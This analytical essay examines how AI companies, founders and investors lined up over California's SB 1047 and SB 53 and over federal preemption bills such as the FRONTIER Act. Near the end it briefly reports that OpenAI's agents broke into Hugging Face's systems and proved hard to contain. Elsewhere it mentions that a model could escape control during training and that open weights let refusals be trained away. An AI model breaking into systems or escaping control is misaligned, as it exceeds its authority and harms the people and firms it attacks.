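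OpenAI and Anthropic are a better comparison because they sell similar products and train models that frontier rules would cover. Yet Brockman funded the network that favors light rules, and Amodei gave to the one that favors strict rules. Compliance costs alone should have put them on the same side, but different beliefs about risk could explain the split. When Anthropic announced its second gift, it asked for a way to "slow or block" the most dangerous models, a request it repeated in its later draft bill.

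Self-interest could also explain the split, in a more complicated way. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and strict rules might hurt less careful rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. In the same announcement, the company asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against competitors that train their models on the outputs of American models. Both would protect its business, whether or not they helped national security.

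The OpenAI employees who funded the Guardrails Alliance are harder to explain by self-interest. Many of them presumably own shares in the company, yet they paid to support rules that could reduce its profits. They may fear a catastrophe or object to any company using its wealth to choose its regulators. Their $200,000 is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, but it probably came from more people. Anthropic employees also gave Bores $168,500, although those donations agreed with their employer's public position.

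Both networks draw most of their known money from people in technology, and both promote AI. People in the industry can still disagree about regulating AI, even if they have worked at the same company. Bores used to work for Palantir, and Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, helped pay for the campaign against him.

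## How founders and investors divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

A campaign donor backs a candidate's whole program, but a company that writes to a legislature about a bill has to take a position on particular rules. Scott Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, wrote two California bills on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after it had passed both chambers with strong majorities, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. He signed SB 53 a year later. The bills applied to many of the same companies, so if a company opposed one and accepted the other, the difference between the rules is a likely reason, although national politics had also changed in between.

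### What each bill required

SB 1047 covered only very large models. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on new data) created another only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

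Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

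SB 1047 proposed a mild form of prior approval, because developers would have to test a model before releasing it. But the developer would run the test and judge the result, and no official had to agree. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported the bill as a bare minimum and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

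SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law lists topics for the framework, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but lets each company decide how much risk is too much. It doesn't forbid the release of any model. The table draws on the final text of SB 1047 and on the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

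| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
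| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required, with standards that the company sets |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown capability | Required for models that the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
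| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30% for later violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Under SB 53, a company just large enough to be fined would pay at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue for each violation.

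SB 53 reaches further than SB 1047 in one respect, because it sets no minimum training cost. Smaller companies will therefore cross its threshold of 10^26 training operations as computing gets cheaper. Those with less than $500 million in revenue must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

### The letters against SB 1047

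Y Combinator, the start-up fund that Altman used to run, organized the founders' letter against the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 founders signed it, and Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* cites roughly 140 AI start-ups. The signatories argued that developers often can't predict how people will use their models, and that liability for misuse would discourage investment.

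The letter is weak evidence of what founders in general thought, because it includes only those who chose to sign. NVCA (2024), in a letter dated August 6, counted more than 4,200 California AI start-ups that had raised venture capital since 2020. Even if every signatory ran a company on that list, they would be about 3% of it. Founders also depend on investors for money and introductions, so some may have signed to please Y Combinator. Others may have signed because they believed its claim that the bill could send them to jail.

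Simon Bain, the founder and head of the San Jose firm OmniIndex, hadn't signed but held similar views. He told ITPro that regulators should stop wasting time on "scaremongering and kill switches" (*Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*).

Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned publicly against SB 1047. Its website, stopsb1047.com, offered a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm made its most detailed case in an August 2 letter to Wiener, where it said that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

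Much of that letter makes the argument for Little Tech. Google can have its own lawyers handle a new rule, while a start-up has to hire outside lawyers and has already spent most of its money on computing power. Start-ups also build on open models, which are cheaper than closed ones. If a rule discourages a large company from publishing its model, small companies lose a supplier even though the rule doesn't apply to them. In the firm's view, SB 1047 would therefore have handicapped entrepreneurs and helped the largest companies.

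The largest companies didn't seem to expect that benefit. According to The Markup, Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. OpenAI also opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that AI needed federal rules instead, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. The companies' opposition doesn't disprove the Little Tech argument, because a company might oppose a rule that hurts it badly even if the rule hurts its rivals more. But it makes it unlikely that the bill would have benefited them.

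Elon Musk was the best-known founder to support SB 1047. On August 26, 2024, he wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill, though he described it as a tough call, and said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. Anthropic came close to supporting the bill after Wiener amended it. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic" the division was, and compared it to the gang fights in *West Side Story*.

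### The claim about jail

The founders' letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) replied on July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so neither an honest mistake nor a wrong prediction about a model would count.

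Wiener was right about the law, and the claim in Y Combinator's letter was wrong. But the bill did at that time require developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, how serious a harm their model might reasonably cause and how likely their precautions were to fail.

Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that nobody can measure those risks precisely, so an officer would have to decide which ones to mention and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote one. It predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable danger, and that the government would then learn very little from the certificate. The fear of prosecution seems exaggerated, since a prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew the statement was false. The prediction about long lists is more plausible, because companies already write their financial disclosures that way.

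Anthropic also asked Wiener to remove the word "perjury". The final text still requires the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury. The enforcement section provides for fines, damages and court orders.

In its letter of August 6, NVCA also warned of imprisonment. It seems to have relied on an old version of the bill, because it objected that developers would have to rule out any "hazardous capability". Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had quoted a different test from the bill, about the unreasonable risk of a critical harm. When NVCA asked Newsom for a veto on September 12, it no longer mentioned prison but still objected to the compliance costs, liability and lack of a national standard.

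### Whether start-ups would have been covered

Wiener told founders that the bill covered only large laboratories. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent over $100 million on training, and that many had raised more than that from investors.

NVCA's own figures suggest that such companies were rare. The 4,200 start-ups it counted had raised $159 billion, an average of about $38 million each. A few enormous companies must account for much of this, so the typical start-up had raised less. Even a start-up that had raised the average amount could not have paid for one covered model's training run with all of that money.

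The firm also predicted that the bill would soon cover many more models, because at least three existing ones already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which came from a small company. The firm also used the wrong threshold, since 3 × 10^25 applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for a model trained from scratch was 10^26, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached it.

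Andreessen Horowitz also warned that computing thresholds become outdated, noting that American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by a speed that a phone now exceeds. A threshold based only on operations would have that problem, but SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a model trained with that many would no longer be covered. Under the final text, a state agency could change the number of operations from 2027, but it could adjust the dollar figures only for inflation.

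The critics had a better case on fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered fine-tuned models regardless of cost, and Anthropic asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost. The final text set the minimum at $10 million. It also counted only a person who trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds as its developer, so Andreessen Horowitz's claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law isn't true of the final text. A start-up that connected a covered model to its own app would have had no duties under the developer rules.

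It could still have lost access to the model if a court had ordered the developer to shut it down, but a customer runs the same risk with any supplier that breaks the law.

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz expected companies to leave California because of SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state. But as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, the bill's definition of a developer contained nothing about doing business in California, and neither did the definition in the final version. If the bill had become law, a court might have had to decide whether it covered developers outside the state.

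### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Y Combinator's letter said that the shutdown requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* explains that once a third party has downloaded a model, the developer no longer controls that copy and cannot switch it off.

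Wiener said that the shutdown requirement had always been limited to models under the developer's control, and that he had already amended the bill to make this clear. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, reading the text as applying that limit only to "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions, and not to the original model. The final text applies the limit to both. It also counts an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

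But the ban on dangerous releases could have restricted open-weight models much more than the shutdown rule. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. The company behind a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and block customers who keep making them. If it publishes the weights, other people can train those refusals away. A developer would therefore have had to consider what its model could do without safeguards, and might have been unable to release the weights of a very capable one.

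SB 1047 could have stopped the publication of the most capable open-weight models, but it would not have ended open-weight AI. The AI Alliance said that no openly available model in 2024 was large enough to be covered, so the effect would have come later. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which gave publishers of less dangerous models some protection. Whether the remaining restriction was a defect depends on one's beliefs about risk, since someone who expects AI to help terrorists make a pathogen would see that restriction as the purpose of the bill.

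Critics who called the bill vague could have pointed to its final definition of a derivative, which seems to include a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals would presumably cost far less, so the definition may have left out the modification that mattered most. This was probably a drafting mistake, and developers had to consider every kind of modification under other parts of the bill.

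Some complaints about vagueness were unfair. According to Wiener, Y Combinator claimed that courts could apply the bill to Google's search algorithm. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but its duties applied only to systems that passed both thresholds. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and Andreessen Horowitz said the bill barely explained the phrase. The final text instead required "reasonable care", which courts have long interpreted in negligence cases.

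### "Regulate use, not development"

Investors' broadest objection was that SB 1047 regulated the wrong activity. The National Venture Capital Association wanted lawmakers to focus on specific high-risk applications. Andreessen Horowitz argued that American technology companies had succeeded because they could research, build and publish freely until they sold a product to the public. It added that existing laws already punish people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, so another law aimed at AI developers would bring almost no benefit.

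This was accurate, since the bill did impose duties before training began. Amending individual clauses couldn't resolve the objection. Newsom vetoed the bill for similar reasons. According to Longterm Wiki, he objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risk of their use, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings.

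Wiener replied that the large laboratories had already promised to do this kind of safety testing, and that the bill would turn their promises into law. He also noted that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had offered another way to reduce catastrophic risk. Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page reply a month later didn't propose one either.

Anthropic argued that developers should be held responsible for how others misuse their models, and should have to investigate such misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. A court won't blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because a laptop can't recognize what it is being used for. But an AI model can in principle learn to refuse, so its developer has some control over how people misuse it.

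Rules about use also come too late for some of the dangers the bill covers. Someone could steal a model before its release, or the model could escape its developer's control during training. And the threat of prison is unlikely to deter a person who is willing to start an epidemic. The investors' argument is much stronger for ordinary harms such as fraud, where the police can catch the offender, the victim can recover the money, and the punishment may deter others.

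### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it would not support SB 1047 as it stood. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", its term for letting the state sue a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It doubted that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do better.

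Anthropic proposed to let each company write its own safety protocol. The state would enforce only honesty about the protocol, unless there was an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal even to people who doubted the danger, since they could skip the precautions at their own risk.

Founders who worried about lawsuits had better grounds than those who worried about jail. Wiener had told founders on July 1 that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic read the bill differently, and Wiener's description isn't true of the final text either. That text allows fines when a violation causes any death, injury or damage to property, or creates an imminent threat to public safety. It also lets the attorney general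 ask a court for an order before any harm has occurred.

The August amendments met many of Anthropic's requests. They removed the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. Wiener said he believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

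He did not adopt several of Anthropic's other requests. Companies would still have had to report an incident within 72 hours, not the 15 days Anthropic wanted. Cloud providers would still have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The definition of critical harm kept a clause about "other grave harms", which Anthropic considered too vague, and audits remained mandatory.

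On August 21 Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei expected companies like Anthropic to find the cost of compliance manageable. He never wrote that Anthropic supported the bill, but his letter was more favorable than anything Google, Meta or OpenAI sent.

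### From liability to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend workable rules. The group, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published its report in June 2025, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. An earlier draft of the bill would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them.

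SB 53 still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's objection to judging models by size was not absolute. He may have minded it less when it meant that developers had to publish a document.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of imposing the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. SB 53 also contains much of what Anthropic had requested in 2024. Companies decide what goes into their safety plans and have 15 days to report most incidents. Unlike SB 1047, the law places no duties on cloud providers and has no clause about other grave harms, and it protects a narrower group of whistleblowers.

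But Anthropic had also wanted liability, which SB 53 leaves to existing law. In his letter of August 2024, Amodei listed three essential elements of a good law, including transparency and a strong incentive to make safety plans effective, because otherwise companies could publish weak plans and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own plan, but it doesn't require the plan to be effective. Anthropic endorsed the law even though it lacked the incentive Amodei had called essential, perhaps because it thought a weak law was better than none, or because it cared less about liability than it had said.

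OpenAI took a position between support and opposition. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. SB 53 includes a small part of what OpenAI requested. It lets developers meet the duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

The shift to disclosure did not win investors over to state regulation of AI. In June 2025 NVCA endorsed a moratorium on state rules that made no exception for transparency, and that August, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future. Both had complained in 2024 that states would produce conflicting rules or interfere with interstate commerce, and the same complaint could be made about a state disclosure law.

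This does not fit well with a simple version of the values explanation, which predicts more tolerance for disclosure rules than for prior approval. Investors may have been willing to accept disclosure rules from Congress but not from 50 state legislatures. They may also have feared that California would start with disclosure and add stricter duties later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation, so this fear would have had some basis.

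### Four positions and three explanations

Andreessen Horowitz had probably invested in few companies that SB 1047 would have covered, but it still had an interest in the outcome because it had backed open-source developers and start-ups that used other companies' models. In its letter, the firm also appealed to principle, arguing that American companies succeed when they can build freely. It didn't estimate how likely a catastrophe was. It called the bill's benefits "essentially nil" because weapons and hacking were already illegal, an objection to the rule that would hold even if the danger were great. The letter is therefore consistent with both the values and the interest explanation, and doesn't show what the firm believed about the risk.

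Investors' views on SB 1047 don't seem to have depended on specific complaints about its text. The amendments dealt with several of these, including perjury and the cost of fine-tuning, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) still asked for a veto. People who write to a legislature have a reason to list every objection they can find, even those that matter little to them.

SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI, so the interest explanation predicts the company's opposition. That opposition fits the risk-belief explanation poorly, because Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He could, however, have believed in the danger and doubted that a state law would reduce it. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported federal regulation in principle.

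Anthropic was about as exposed to the bill as OpenAI, and it also thought such rules would ideally be federal. The two companies disagreed about whether California should wait for Congress. Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three years and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Someone who expected the danger in 20 years could have agreed with the rest of his letter and still opposed the bill. Beliefs about risk seem to explain this disagreement better than compliance costs, which should have affected both companies similarly.

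Anthropic's interests were not identical to OpenAI's, though. It presented itself as a pioneer of safety policies and noted that some competitors had none, so a mandate would have burdened those competitors more. Its July letter also asked for changes that would have reduced its own burdens. Its request for liability after a catastrophe is the hardest to explain by self-interest, since such liability could have ruined Anthropic if its own model had been responsible. But a company that trusted its precautions might have preferred that remote risk to regular state supervision.

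Musk's company xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so he might have gained if the bill had slowed the leaders. But xAI would have faced the same rules and costs once it trained a covered model, and Musk had warned about AI long before he had a laboratory of his own. His position fits the risk-belief explanation better than the others. It is also compatible with xAI's later lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota, which were not about catastrophe. But Musk committed himself to little by posting on X two days before the Assembly's final vote, after Wiener had finished amending the bill. Anthropic had proposed detailed changes in writing a month earlier.

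## Federal preemption and national AI rules

While California argued over SB 1047 and SB 53, legislators in other states were writing AI bills too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Opponents had to fight these bills one state at a time, and in May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after CCIA asked him to veto it. A single act of Congress could override such laws in every state, so many founders and investors made preemption their main demand.

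Congress can preempt state laws on a subject without regulating it, leaving the subject covered only by general laws, such as those against fraud. If Congress does set a standard, it can forbid states from adding requirements (a ceiling) or let them set stricter ones (a floor).

### From a moratorium to a White House framework

In the summer of 2025, the Republicans' budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) supported it in a June 26 letter, claiming that contradictory state laws pose "existential risks" to early-stage companies. NVCA wanted the moratorium "paired with thoughtful, adaptive federal standards", but as Amodei later pointed out, it came with no federal alternative. NVCA was therefore willing to give up state rules and wait for federal ones. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from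 the bill.

That November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On December 11 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not repeal any state laws. Its legal theory remains largely untested, partly because Colorado replaced its AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were still suing over it. Butler's group said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Federal pressure may have helped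 weaken the law, although Colorado had already postponed it once.

In January 2026 a coalition asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Its members argued that a few states could end up setting rules for the whole country, and that start-ups can't absorb compliance costs the way large firms can. They denied wanting AI left unregulated, saying that existing laws would still apply while Congress wrote a national framework (R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). But a pause would also change the bargaining, because a company already free of California's law has less reason to accept a federal law that replaces it and can let the negotiations drag on.

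The White House published its own framework in March. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and would let states keep laws on child protection, fraud, zoning and their own use of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer when someone else used its model unlawfully. Andreessen Horowitz had made similar arguments against SB 1047. In 2024, Anthropic had proposed nearly the opposite, that developers be liable after a catastrophe.

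### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, writing that she was motivated by news of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the preemption.

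The two representatives then split the 269-page draft into separate bills and introduced the one containing the safety rules, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The table draws on the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Each group of developers also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
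|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Let a licensed outside organization assess whether its precautions are adequate |

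The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Developers would not need a licence to release a model, but the power to suspend one is far stricter than anything in SB 53.

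The bill would shield more companies from state rules than it would bring under federal ones. The clause that blocks new state duties on catastrophic risk protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. A developer just below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would have none of its federal duties either. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

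In December, Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed AI bill, was still objecting to a three-year ban on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith). The July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption clause has no expiry date or delayed start. Large developers, however, would have up to a year to publish their first safety frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*).

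### The state laws in dispute

According to Trahan's office, the preemption clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, another safety law for frontier models, shortly before the June draft appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

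These laws probably demand little that the leading laboratories don't already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. Companies can accept such laws easily, and it is hard to argue that the laws threaten innovation at those companies.

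OpenAI backed four California bills in September 2026, and Governor Newsom signed two of them the same day. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria for recognizing independent organizations that can assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, and they must meet standards for independence and record-keeping, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

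OpenAI gave up little by supporting these two laws. Its support came too late to influence the legislature, and neither law by itself forces the company to submit a model to an audit. Still, OpenAI admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities (The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

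### Do differing state laws hurt start-ups?

The investors' public case for preemption is largely about start-ups, but it includes few measurements. NVCA cited more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures, and the January coalition cited hundreds, but by CCIA's count only about one in nine bills became law in 2025. Neither letter gives a figure for what any start-up has spent to comply with state AI laws.

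CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output, and CCIA supplied both assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it measures a gain to the Treasury and doesn't show what a small company pays for legal advice.

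Relatively few state AI laws govern the people who build models. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, counted 12% of state AI laws as targeting developers directly. At that share, about 16 of the 131 AI laws that states passed in 2025 would do so. A ban on state regulation of AI development would therefore remove only a small part of the patchwork of state laws. Start-ups would still face costs from the other laws. For example, a start-up that sells a chatbot has to follow laws on chatbots even if another company built the model.

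The frontier laws are the weakest example of harm to start-ups, because few start-ups come near the thresholds in SB 53. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act cite a similar exemption in its favor. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-introduced it, said that it focuses on a handful of companies and spares start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). If an exemption like that protects start-ups from a federal law, it protects them from SB 53 too. Start-ups could still be harmed indirectly, through the models they build on, as Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024.

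The cost argument is more convincing for other kinds of law. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use for this. He expected some services to withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. A small company with one lawyer or none could well do so. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has no minimum company size, so it applies to start-ups too.

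But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve these problems. It lets states keep laws that protect minors and most rules on how people and businesses use AI. Its preemption clause is about catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would survive too. The June draft would have overridden AB 2013, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), but would have left most rules on AI use in place. Of the federal proposals since 2025, the ten-year moratorium would have done the most to relieve start-ups of conflicting rules, but it would also have removed the most protection.

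### One national rule or none

Almost everyone in the industry says they want a national standard. A better test of their position is whether they will support a specific federal proposal that would bind companies. NVCA backed the moratorium, which would have bound only the states. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Microsoft are on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, which also covers Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI developers apply to have regulations modified or waived. Supporting a bill that would loosen rules is consistent with supporting a federal safety law, but it is no evidence that the three companies would do so.

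The FRONTIER Act would set a binding national rule, and the industry responded to it cautiously. Less than a week after the bill was introduced, Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations, none of them an AI company or an investors' association. One was the Foundation for American Innovation, whose economist Samuel Hammond praised the bill for leaving most of the industry alone. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the debate without endorsing the bill. Trahan presumably chose the quotations, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it opposed the bill. But companies that had demanded a national standard for years had reason to support the bill publicly.

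Anthropic has been much more specific. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026)). It also proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that would rise with each repeated violation, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic would accept preemption in return for strict federal rules, whereas NVCA had wanted preemption first.

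OpenAI's position has changed more. It previously agreed with the Trump administration that states should not write their own AI rules, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *OpenAI pede ao Congresso dos EUA normas de segurança obrigatórias para IA*. On June 2, 2026, it published its own blueprint for a federal law, in the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft (Khan 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September it called for mandatory national rules and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted.

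The September proposal includes testing standards, independent assessments, incident reports and evaluation "gates" before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A "gate" could mean that a company must test a model before releasing it, or that the model must pass the test, and only the second would be a prior-approval rule. OpenAI asked for one binding rule but didn't name a bill for Congress to pass, so it's unclear from the request how strict a rule it would accept.

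OpenAI changed its mind within months, which a lasting distrust of regulation can't explain. OpenAI said it did so because AI could speed up its own development, which fits the explanation based on beliefs about risk. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff had seen firsthand how hard such agents are to contain. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that expects regulation after such an incident has a financial reason to help write it. OpenAI wanted the rules to apply only to a small group of well-funded laboratories. Such rules would cover OpenAI but spare start-ups and researchers, so the company was probably not trying to burden smaller rivals.

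The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, between the administration and leading AI companies, was voluntary and could not override a state law or force a company to do anything. A company could therefore join it whether it wanted a strict federal law or hoped to avoid one.

### Preemption after the November election

The election made preemption without a federal standard much harder to obtain. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would change its federal standard from a ceiling on state rules to a floor, expand incident reporting, and add audits and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

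A federal floor would remove much of what companies hoped to gain. A developer would have to follow federal law and then check whether California or New York demanded more. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective, which is difficult if one state requires faster incident reports and another requires better audits. At the December panel, Butler suggested that Congress instead match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have a single standard in practice, because states would have less reason to add to it.

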